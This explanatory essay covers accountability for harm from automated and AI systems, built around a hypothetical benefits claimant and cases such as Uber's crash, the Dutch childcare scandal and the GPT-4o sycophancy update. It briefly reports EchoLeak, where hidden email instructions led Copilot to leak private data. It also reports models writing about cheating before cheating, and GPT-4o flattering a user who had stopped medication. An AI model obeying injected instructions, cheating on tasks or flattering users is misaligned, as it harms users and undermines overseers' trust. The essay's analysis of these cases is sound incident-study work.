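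A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It could have checked the cabin videos for operators who were not watching the road, but it rarely did. The NTSB attributed these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely, and called on the federal road safety agency to make companies submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time.

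The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez neglected a real duty, so the prosecution was defensible. But the company had chosen to rely on people watching for rare errors, and had then reduced the number of people watching from two to one. A court deciding only whether the operator broke the law doesn't need to examine that choice. Readers should be suspicious of any investigation of an AI system that finds fault only with the human overseer.

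### What investigators need from an AI system

Fire and impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer. The Tupolev's was badly damaged, but the BFU and the manufacturer read its memory chip bit by bit. Because each device stored data about the other aircraft, they also recovered data from much of the Boeing's last minute. An AI system is easier to examine in some ways, since investigators don't have to recover it from wreckage, but the evidence can be lost without any physical damage.

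*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need when an AI agent causes harm. It draws on the study of human error in fields such as aviation and divides the causes into three types. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered in use. Cognitive errors, a term that does not assume a human-like mind, are observable faults in how the agent handled that information, such as overlooking an input.

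Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to fetch payslips from a payroll service, and the agent reports that a claimant has none. The service had rejected the agent's request because it had received too many requests that minute (a contextual factor). The scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, cut off the error message (a system factor). The model then took the empty reply to mean that the claimant had no payslips (a cognitive error). A reviewer sees "no payslip found" and refuses the claim, as the manual requires.

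Investigators can separate these causes only if somebody has kept the right records:

| Evidence | What it should include | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Every prompt, outside input, reasoning trace, action and output, with times, for each component | That the scaffolding received an error and the model did not |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, settings, training methods, and a log of changes | Whether a recent update began cutting off messages |
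| Tool records | Tool version, permissions, each request and reply, errors, and the tool's state before and after | That the payroll service refused the request |

The log of changes matters because changes that each seem harmless can combine to cause harm, even when no one has made a bad decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

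A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes while working through a task. It can reveal a false assumption, and in one set of tests OpenAI's models wrote about cheating before they did it. But a trace does not always reflect what produced the action, so it cannot prove or rule out misconduct on its own. Investigators should treat it as a lead and check it against the tool records.

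Outsiders rarely get this much information. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the defences had missed the hidden instructions, but not whether the model had failed to recognise them as untrustworthy or had recognised them and complied anyway. Those two faults might well need different repairs.

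Logs also expire. At the time of the study, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. Ana's appeal took eight weeks. If an agent had handled her claim on those default terms, the record would have been deleted before anyone knew there was something to investigate. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or more serious. A sensible minimum for the benefits office would be the full period in which a claimant can appeal, plus time for someone to read the ruling. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems that agents use to carry information between steps may not be good enough for tracing an incident, so the office should not rely on the agent's memory as its log.

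Even with complete logs, running the same case again may not produce the same behaviour. Many models choose their words partly at random. The vendor may have replaced the model since, a web page may have changed, and the payroll service will probably not be overloaded when investigators try again. To repeat the incident faithfully, they need a working copy of the original model, the random seed if there was one, and everything the tools returned. Even then, small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change the result.

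The investigator therefore has to repeat the test many times. Suppose the agent mishandles an overloaded payroll service in 2% of attempts. Twenty repetitions would all succeed about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and the vendor could honestly report that it was unable to reproduce the problem. The investigator would need about 150 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. When a vendor says it could not reproduce a fault, the office should ask how many times it tried and on which version.

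## Answering for harm that was nobody's fault

Suppose the investigation into Ana's case confirms that the vendor, the reviewer and the managers all met their standards. Ana still went eight weeks without money. This is blameless harm, meaning harm that occurs even though everyone involved acted properly given the rules and information they had. If the office concludes that nobody owes her anything because nobody did wrong, she bears the loss from the failure of a system she did not choose.

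After the appeal ruling, the office knows that two four-weekly wages can be paid in one month, so if it refuses someone for that reason again, it can no longer say that nobody was at fault.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or having no choice. Ignorance does not excuse someone who ought to have known, and one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known. He also rejected blaming everyone, because that treats the clerk who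 objected the same as the director who overruled her.

This works well when somebody has a bad excuse, as at the Post Office, where it would identify the people who knew that Horizon could produce false data. It works less well in Ana's case, where everyone involved has a good excuse.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility for harm. Manufacturers and operators normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its own rules while in use, nobody may be able to do either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

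An AI agent that chooses its own steps in situations nobody listed beforehand is a better example of this gap than the benefits model, because a tester could have found the model's problem with second paydays by checking a calendar.

### Who is left to answer

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, because someone always chose to deploy the machine. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that investigators can rarely trace every cause in aviation or pharmaceuticals either, yet the people who made decisions about design, deployment and governance are still held responsible. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. By the tribunal's account, the airline had in effect suggested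 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

This answer fits the benefits office quite well. After the trial before launch, the managers could predict about 700 wrongful refusals a year, though not that Ana's would be one of them. They chose to accept that risk, so they should answer for it. But answering for a risk is different from being guilty of taking it. Deciding every claim by hand would also produce wrongful refusals, and no office could pay benefits if every mistake made its managers blameworthy.

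Another answer is that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this is possible if the organisation faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and can act on its judgement. Its judgement may differ from those of its members. To adapt one of Pettit's examples, suppose three managers vote on whether reviewers must ask for payslips, and each will agree only if she answers yes to three questions.

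| Manager | Could the wage record mislead? | Would payslips help? | Is there time? | Vote on payslips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The managers unanimously reject payslips, although each question got a yes from a majority of them. If they had voted on the questions separately, the office would have adopted payslips. Each manager voted sensibly given her own answers, and the result came from the way the office combined their votes.

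Pettit worries that if we hold only individuals responsible, people could organise themselves so that nobody has to answer for the harm they do together. This is a good reason to say that the office failed Ana even if no one in it did. It designed a second check that used the same data as the first, and it filed appeal rulings where the people who wrote the manual would never see them. Pettit does not think holding an organisation responsible excuses individuals who also did wrong. Fining a benefits office has a practical drawback, because the fine comes out of public money, some of which might otherwise have gone to claimants.

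Pettit's answer helps less when the design was sound too, as in the variation where an employer's payroll clerk mistyped a payslip. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret. Others will rightly try to console him by saying it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too quickly. Agent-regret can also include a wish to make amends, which would make no sense for a bystander.

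Trystan Goetze applied this idea to AI in *Mind the Gap* (2022), arguing that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm their systems cause even when they are not to blame. They are connected to the harm in a way that strangers are not, much as parents are to a window their child has broken. On this view, the benefits office may be right to tell Ana "we did nothing wrong", but its letter should not end there. The argument does not settle how much anyone owes her. A feeling of responsibility also cannot replace a rule, since the vendor's engineers may never hear of her.

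### The moral crumple zone

Asking people to take responsibility without guilt is risky, because the person nearest to the harm is likely to end up with all of the responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

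One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators mistakenly reduced the flow of cooling water, which made the accident worse. Many early accounts blamed them, although the control panel had misled them.

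In the benefits office, the reviewer is the obvious crumple zone because her name is on Ana's refusal. The office can check by comparing the blame she gets with what she could have changed that day. It should also read the vendor's contract for clauses saying that the customer's staff remain responsible for every decision. Such a clause may be reasonable if reviewers have the payslips and the time to read them, but otherwise it assigns them blame in advance. The office should not tell the press that "human error" caused a refusal unless the investigation found that it did. Someone can be a crumple zone and still be partly at fault. Uber's test driver was arguably a crumple zone for the company's decisions, but she had also been looking at her phone.

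Institutions can blame the machine as well. In 2023, the families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, claiming that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that physicians had approved. As Killoran and Park recount, the families alleged that the company knew 90% of the tool's denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The 90% figure comes only from denials that were appealed, and the patients who appealed may have had stronger cases than the rest. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. If a court accepts that defence, it should then ask what those reviewers could see and change.

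Killoran and Park agree that AI cannot be morally responsible, but they think institutions can learn from the public's habit of blaming it. They sort complaints into three types:

- "I don't know how it works" suggests that the institution has explained too little.
- "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people have lost control to the system.
- "It should never allow that" suggests that the system has broken a moral or safety norm.

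The benefits office could sort its complaints this way in an afternoon. But Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the type of complaint identifies the real fault. Ana might say she does not know how the model works when the actual problem is the manual.

### Four duties, and who owes them

Much of the difficulty comes from treating responsibility as a single thing that one guilty party must carry. It includes at least four duties, which can fall on different people: to explain what happened, to compensate, to repair the system and to accept a sanction. For Ana, they might fall like this:

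| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | The office, through a named manager | A letter and a meeting about what the model flagged and why the review missed it | It made the decision and holds the file |
| Compensate | The office | Her missed payments, her extra costs and a sum for distress | It chose the system and benefits from it |
| Repair | The vendor for the model, the managers for the manual | Averaging four-weekly wages; requiring payslips before a refusal | Only they can make these changes |
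| Accept a sanction | Nobody, on these facts | No discipline and no fine | Everyone met their standards |

Suppose Ana's benefit is €250 a week and she missed eight weeks of it. That €2,000 was already hers, so paying it late does not compensate her for anything. She also paid €120 in overdraft and late-rent fees, and the office might add €180 for the worry. The office can try to recover part of this €300 from the vendor, but Ana should not have to wait while they argue.

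The reviewer has a smaller part. She should tell the investigators what she saw, and she may want to tell Ana she is sorry. The office should let her do so if Ana agrees, but should not send her in place of a manager. The office owes Ana an explanation even if it doesn't restore her trust.

Keeping the duty to compensate separate from the question of fault lets the office pay quickly, because paying is no longer an admission of fault. An institution could abuse this by paying people so that nobody looks for wrongdoing. The office should never make a payment conditional on silence, and sanctions should still follow if the investigation finds that someone hid the fault.

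### Who responds in practice

Companies make statements after AI incidents far more often than they pay anyone. Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI controversies drawn mainly from news reports. These were some of the responses:

| Response | Share of incidents | Who most often acts |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51% | AI companies |
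| Investigation | 34% | Regulators and governments |
| Start of legal action | 17% | Affected users |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% | Regulators and governments |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% | AI companies |
| Compensation | 6% | AI companies |

There were about eight statements for every case of compensation. Because the statements include denials and excuses, far fewer than half of the incidents led to a real explanation. The people harmed took part mainly by suing or protesting, and had almost no recorded part in deciding on compensation or changes. More than one type of party, such as a company and a regulator, took part in the same response in only 29% of incidents.

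These figures are rough. News reports miss private settlements and quiet repairs, and some controversies, such as an offensive photo filter, may leave nobody with a loss to compensate. A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human coders on 87% of actions and 79% of the parties involved, so the numbers for rare responses could be fairly inaccurate. But the gap between talking and paying is too large for such errors to explain easily.

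### What the law would give Ana

The law has several ways to make someone pay, and only some require fault.

| Route | What Ana would have to show | Who pays | Likely result for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused her loss | The careless party or its insurer | Nothing, since everyone met the standard |
| Liability without fault | A defect, or an activity the law treats as risky, caused a type of loss the law covers | The producer or operator | Depends on whether the law covers lost income |
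| No-fault fund | Her harm falls within the scheme | Taxpayers or an industry levy | A fairly quick payment, if such a fund exists |

Killoran and Park match designers to product liability, deployers to negligence and users to contributory negligence. Contributory negligence usually reduces an injured person's compensation because she was careless herself, so it would not help Ana.

No-fault funds exist mainly for physical injuries. New Zealand has run one for accidents since 1974, and in exchange people generally cannot sue for compensatory damages over injuries it covers. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. Some harm will happen even if everyone is careful, so both funds spread the cost over those who benefit from the activity. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that saves money by using a model.

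The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates, or through the lack of a security update, if these were under their control. The directive covers products that come onto the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

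The rules on evidence in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive may matter most to someone suing an AI company. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. In the Horizon prosecutions, courts applied nearly the opposite presumption, that the computer system was working properly.

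But Ana would probably get nothing. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, and neither discrimination nor a breach of privacy is enough on its own. If eight weeks without money had caused a recognised illness, she might have a claim against the vendor, as the manufacturer, but not against the office, which only used the model. She would also have to prove that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Where national law still allows this defence, the vendor could argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to argue for a defect involving a calendar.

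The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI's output. It could have applied to financial loss or discrimination wherever national law compensates for them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was a real loss for people wronged by a careless office, but it makes little difference to Ana, who would still have had to find somebody at fault.

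She might have a claim under the GDPR if the office broke data protection rules, or under national law on public bodies. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is for the office to set up its own compensation scheme.

### Whether paying without fault makes people careless

Critics ask why an institution would bother to be careful if it pays regardless of how careful it was. Its incentive to be careful depends mostly on whose money it pays with.

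Suppose the office wrongfully refuses 700 claims a year, and each refusal costs the claimant an average of €300 on top of the missed payments. The office could reduce these refusals to 450 by letting software clear flags that match the payslips, as described earlier, at a cost of €60,000 a year. Under negligence law, an office that already meets the accepted standard pays no damages either way, so the change would only cost it money. If it had to compensate claimants for every wrongful refusal, having 250 fewer would save it €75,000 a year, which is more than the change costs.

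The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that people who pay only when they are careless have no financial reason to go beyond the required standard or to do less of the risky activity. The size of the payment matters too. If the office paid only €200 per case, the change would save €50,000 and the accountants would reject it, even though claimants would still be losing €300 each.

The evidence from other no-fault schemes is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that American no-fault car insurance laws, which limit lawsuits between drivers, led to more road deaths, although other economists have found little effect. Workers' compensation also pays regardless of fault, but employers with many injuries usually pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American workplace deaths would be more than 20% higher without it. These estimates come from statistical comparisons,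 not experiments, but they fit the idea that no-fault payment encourages care when whoever controls the risk also pays for the harm.

The benefits office should therefore pay compensation from its operating budget, not from a central government fund or the money for benefits. Its contract with the vendor could require the vendor to pay a share when an error starts in the model. Individual reviewers should pay nothing, for the same reason that a just culture does not punish honest mistakes. Because the office would save money by refusing to admit errors, the appeal body should decide who qualifies for compensation.

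### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly treating parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. It used a risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). Officials examined high-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include the reasons for a high score.

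The model helped choose whom to investigate, but most of the damage came from what officials did next. Under a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, a small mistake or a missing document could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. According to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks*, a Politico article copied by Against Child Trafficking, tens of thousands of families fell into poverty, some victims killed themselves, and authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care.

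This harm was not blameless, though some officials could say they had followed the rules. The tax authority should have removed records of dual nationality in 2014, yet it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection regulator called the authority's use of these records "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" and fined it, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. A parliamentary report found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to a copy of the Politico article in the AI Incident Database. The government resigned. The regulator's two fines, €2.75 million and €3.7 million, mostly moved money from one part of the state to another.

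In this case, the government decided in 2020 to compensate parents without first working out which official had wronged each of them. It expected a few thousand victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

Every recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. The calculation includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, for material harm, and €500 for each half-year of trouble. For a parent who lost €20,000 and had eight years of trouble, those two items come to €13,000. The average award was €40,418, and about 60% of recognised parents received no more than the minimum. Each parent also gets a case handler, who writes down their story, explains what happened in each year and apologises on behalf of the government.

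That part of the scheme seems to have gone fairly well. Parents gave the assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10, according to the state secretary's answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The same answers and the progress report contain much worse figures on speed and cost:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Recognised parents whom the first check had failed to recognise | 14,805 |
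| Times a court set a deadline for a decision | 17,937 |
| Times the agency missed that deadline | 14,083 |
| Objections still open at the end of 2025 | 8,703 |
| Spending to the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Expected total | €11.6 billion |

The agency missed almost four in five court-set deadlines. Only about €1.7 billion of the spending to date was basic compensation. The rest covered expenses such as clearing debts, further damages, local support and running the scheme. The agency's staff grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. A parent could go through a first check, a full assessment, an objection and a separate claim for further damages, and the agency needed staff for each step.

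The delays continued through 2026. SGH, a foundation that handles many claims for further damages, was completing about 300 a month in September, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target of making an offer to everyone entitled by the end of 2027. Over the 15 months from October, SGH would complete 4,500 claims at the September rate, compared with about 10,100 at the required rate. Moinat, a member of parliament, told the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claims. In October, the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*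 (2026).

Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, had been one of the officials who warned about the injustice early on. In October 2026 she still hoped to finish by the end of 2027, though local support will run until 2030 (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). Investigators were examining a "data vault" at the finance ministry containing sensitive documents that the parliamentary inquiry had never received. If those documents are relevant to individual parents, the explanations those parents received may be incomplete.

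The scheme may also have paid many people who were not victims. Drawing on seven sources and internal emails and memos, the newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without good reason (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised them as victims because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Its own records showed that many had received such letters, and government auditors later confirmed that those records were accurate. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

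At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments would cost €600 million, or about 5% of the expected total. Ministers had a decent reason to believe parents, since the state had refused to for years. But searching the state's own letters would have required nothing from the parents. A better scheme might have paid a smaller sum immediately on the parent's word and checked official records before paying the rest. The benefits office can easily do this for Ana, because it already has a record of when she was refused and how much she missed.

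Dutch courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother on 25 November 2026. The state had argued that it owed them nothing beyond a payment they had already received under a scheme for children. The court agreed that the rules the state broke in dealing with the mother protect only applicants. But it found that the state had recovered or withheld large sums for eight years, could foresee that this would cause the family serious hardship, and had a separate duty to consider the children's interests. The court called the case exceptional and said its ruling does not cover all children of affected parents. It has not yet set an amount and urged both sides to settle.

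## Deciding what to change and checking that the change worked

Compensating Ana doesn't help the next claimant who has two paydays in a month. To help that person, the managers of the benefits office have to use the investigators' findings to decide what to do with the model.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The harm was bad luck and no cheap change would prevent a repeat | A payroll clerk mistyped a payslip |
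| Amend | Investigators found a fault that someone can repair and test | The model counts wages by calendar month |
| Restrict | The system fails on a group or task that staff can identify | It does badly on irregular wages but well on housing costs |
| Suspend | Nobody knows the cause or how far it extends, and staff can manage without the system | Dozens of flags make no sense to anyone |
| Retire | No affordable repair would reduce the harm to a level the office could defend | Reviewers clear 10% of false flags and there is no money for more staff |

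The office can combine these. For Ana's problem, it would restrict the model at once by leaving the flags off for people paid every four weeks, then amend it when the vendor has a corrected version.

Managers tend to favour keeping a system they chose and paid for. They can partly correct for this by asking whether they would buy the model today, knowing what they now know. They also have to consider what would replace it. The careful office would lose a lot by retiring the model, because claims picked at random are much less likely to be improper than flagged ones. The rubber-stamping office, which wrongly refuses 3,150 people a year, might be better off without it.

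### Bad luck or a fault

Suppose some of the people the office wrongly refuses can't pay their rent and are evicted. The office expects four such evictions a year, based on its records, but this year there were nine. Before changing anything, managers should ask whether the increase is evidence of a fault or could just be chance.

If the evictions are independent of each other, the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen in a fixed period, gives the chance of each result:

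| Evictions in a year | Chance of at least this many if four are expected | Chance if the true rate has doubled to eight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 81% |
| 7 | 11% | 69% |
| 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 9 | 2% | 41% |

Nine or more evictions would happen by chance in only about one year in fifty, so the managers should suspect a fault. The probability of a fault also depends on how common faults are, so the one-in-fifty figure doesn't mean a fault is 98% likely. Suppose that one year in ten brings a fault that doubles the rate. Over a century, the office would see nine or more evictions in about two of the 90 normal years and four of the ten faulty ones, so about two-thirds of the years like this one would involve a fault.

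The last column shows a bigger problem. If the rate had doubled, the office would still see fewer than nine evictions in 59% of years, so a rule of "investigate at nine" would usually miss the increase. And if the office tracks twenty kinds of harm, each with four expected cases, there is a 35% chance that at least one of them reaches nine by chance alone.

The calculation also fails if the evictions are connected, for example if one landlord evicted five tenants on the same day. So someone should read the nine files, which takes a few days and may well settle the matter. If seven of the nine claimants had two paydays in one month, the office has found the fault. In Ana's case, one file was enough. To avoid outcome bias, that person should also read some similar files that ended well.

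### When an expected harm still calls for change

Suppose instead that there were four evictions, the number expected. A manager might conclude that the system is working as intended and stop investigating.

But four was only a forecast that the office made from its own records. Nobody asked claimants, or anyone who answers to them, whether four evictions a year were acceptable in exchange for stopping 1,350 improper claims. After a few years in the annual report, a forecast like this can become an allowance without anyone deciding that it should. The office could publish the number with its reasons and seek approval for it, much as Green proposes for the algorithm itself. This wouldn't commit the office to having no evictions, which no office could promise.

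The total also doesn't show whether the harm is concentrated in one group. Suppose all four evicted people had irregular wages, and that such people make up 10% of those wrongly refused. If evictions were random among those wrongly refused, the chance that all four would be in that group is one in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Even if an analyst had checked twenty groups of that size, the chance of finding one that contained all four would be only about one in 500. The model may treat these claimants no worse than others, but they may have less in savings, so the same error harms them more. That would still be a good reason to review their files first and pay them while they wait.

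Sometimes the remedy is so cheap that the rate hardly matters. The careful office refuses 2,050 claims a year, rightly or wrongly. A ten-minute phone call before each refusal, to ask whether the claimant can explain the flag and is behind on rent, would take about 340 hours a year and cost about €12,000 at €35 an hour. If the calls prevented two of the four evictions, each would cost €6,000 to prevent, and the office would probably struggle to defend refusing to pay that.

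Conversely, nine evictions may have happened because a court cleared its backlog of housing cases, in which case changing the model would achieve nothing.

### Ranking the remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do something. The strongest remedy removes the hazard, and the weakest is a warning to be more careful around it. The recommendations made after a midair collision over Washington in January 2025 include every kind of remedy.

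An Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had placed a helicopter route very near the approach path to one of the runways. The FAA had not regularly reviewed the route, and it relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Only 75 feet of altitude separated the two paths where they overlapped, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. Earlier warnings included more than 15,200 air separation incidents since 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

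| Remedy | For Ana's problem | After the Washington collision | What people must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Stop flagging claims for monthly changes in income | Close the helicopter route when aircraft are using the runway | Very little |
| Redesign | Average four-weekly wages | Keep helicopter routes vertically separate from approach paths | To preserve the feature in later designs |
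| Add a technical barrier | Software rejects a refusal that has no payslip attached | Equipment warns pilots aloud about nearby aircraft | To respond when it intervenes |
| Change the procedure | The manual tells reviewers to ask for payslips | Supervisors record when one controller covers two positions | To do it every time |
| Retrain | An hour's course on pay cycles | Yearly simulator training on the limits of visual separation | To do it every time, months after the course |

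Ana's problem affects about 60 people a year. If the office changes only the manual, and reviewers remember to ask for payslips 80% of the time, 12 of those people will still wrongly lose their payments. None will if the vendor averages the wages correctly.

The ranking is only a rough guide, because a strong remedy can move a risk somewhere else. If the model ignored monthly changes in income, it would miss people whose pay really had risen. Helicopters that cannot use one route have to fly another, so the NTSB also asked the FAA to designate a safe alternative. A barrier can also be switched off or broken. Because of security concerns, the Army crew were flying without broadcasting their position, and investigators found that the equipment would not have worked even if they had switched it on (Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026)).

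Training can support the stronger remedies. The NTSB asked the FAA to improve the alarm that warns controllers of a possible collision and then to train them to use it.

### Why reviews drift towards retraining

Retraining reviewers appeals to a review team because the team can usually arrange it with little outside help, whereas changing the benefits model requires the vendor's cooperation and adding a technical barrier requires a budget. A training course can also be finished within a month, and reporting that every reviewer completed it looks like a result.

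The way people investigate also matters, since an investigator who starts with the reviewer will probably end with advice about the reviewer.

Retraining can also look effective when it isn't. Suppose the nine evictions were bad luck, the office sends everyone on a course, and there are four the next year. There was a 98% chance of fewer than nine even if the course had no effect. A fairer test would be to train half the reviewers first and compare the two halves on seeded cases. The office could also ask whether a perfectly trained reviewer would have caught the error. In Ana's case, even that reviewer would have missed it, because the file held only the misleading wage record.

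Adding another check, the other popular answer, can make things worse. Suppose the office requires a second signature on every refusal. The first reviewers take less care because they know a colleague will look again, and they clear 70% of false flags instead of 80%. That leaves 1,050 wrongful refusals. The second reviewers assume the first ones checked properly and catch only 30% of them. The office now wrongly refuses 735 people a year, up from 700, and pays for a second reading of 2,400 files. The claimants in those files also wait longer for a decision and can't appeal until they receive it.

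Each reviewer can also say afterwards that the other one signed. If the office wants a second check, the second reviewer should look at different evidence, such as payslips, and have sole responsibility for that part. Managers should also remove checks that catch nothing, because otherwise each investigation will add another required signature.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had several checks in place when it released the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. It replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

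OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. During one stage of training, a model writes answers, the company scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

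| Check before launch | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good results, but no test measured flattery |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |

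The company had to choose between good numbers and the testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the term for this kind of flattery, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone called the new version sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to that report, managers went ahead because users who had the new version came back more often. If that is right, giving the team the power to stop the launch would have helped more than better tests.

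OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its published specification for how models should behave had a whole section on it. But OpenAI had no test before launch to check whether a model followed the rule.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly after it reached everyone on a Friday. By Sunday night the company had changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But the rollback may not have removed the whole problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them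 as no person ever had.

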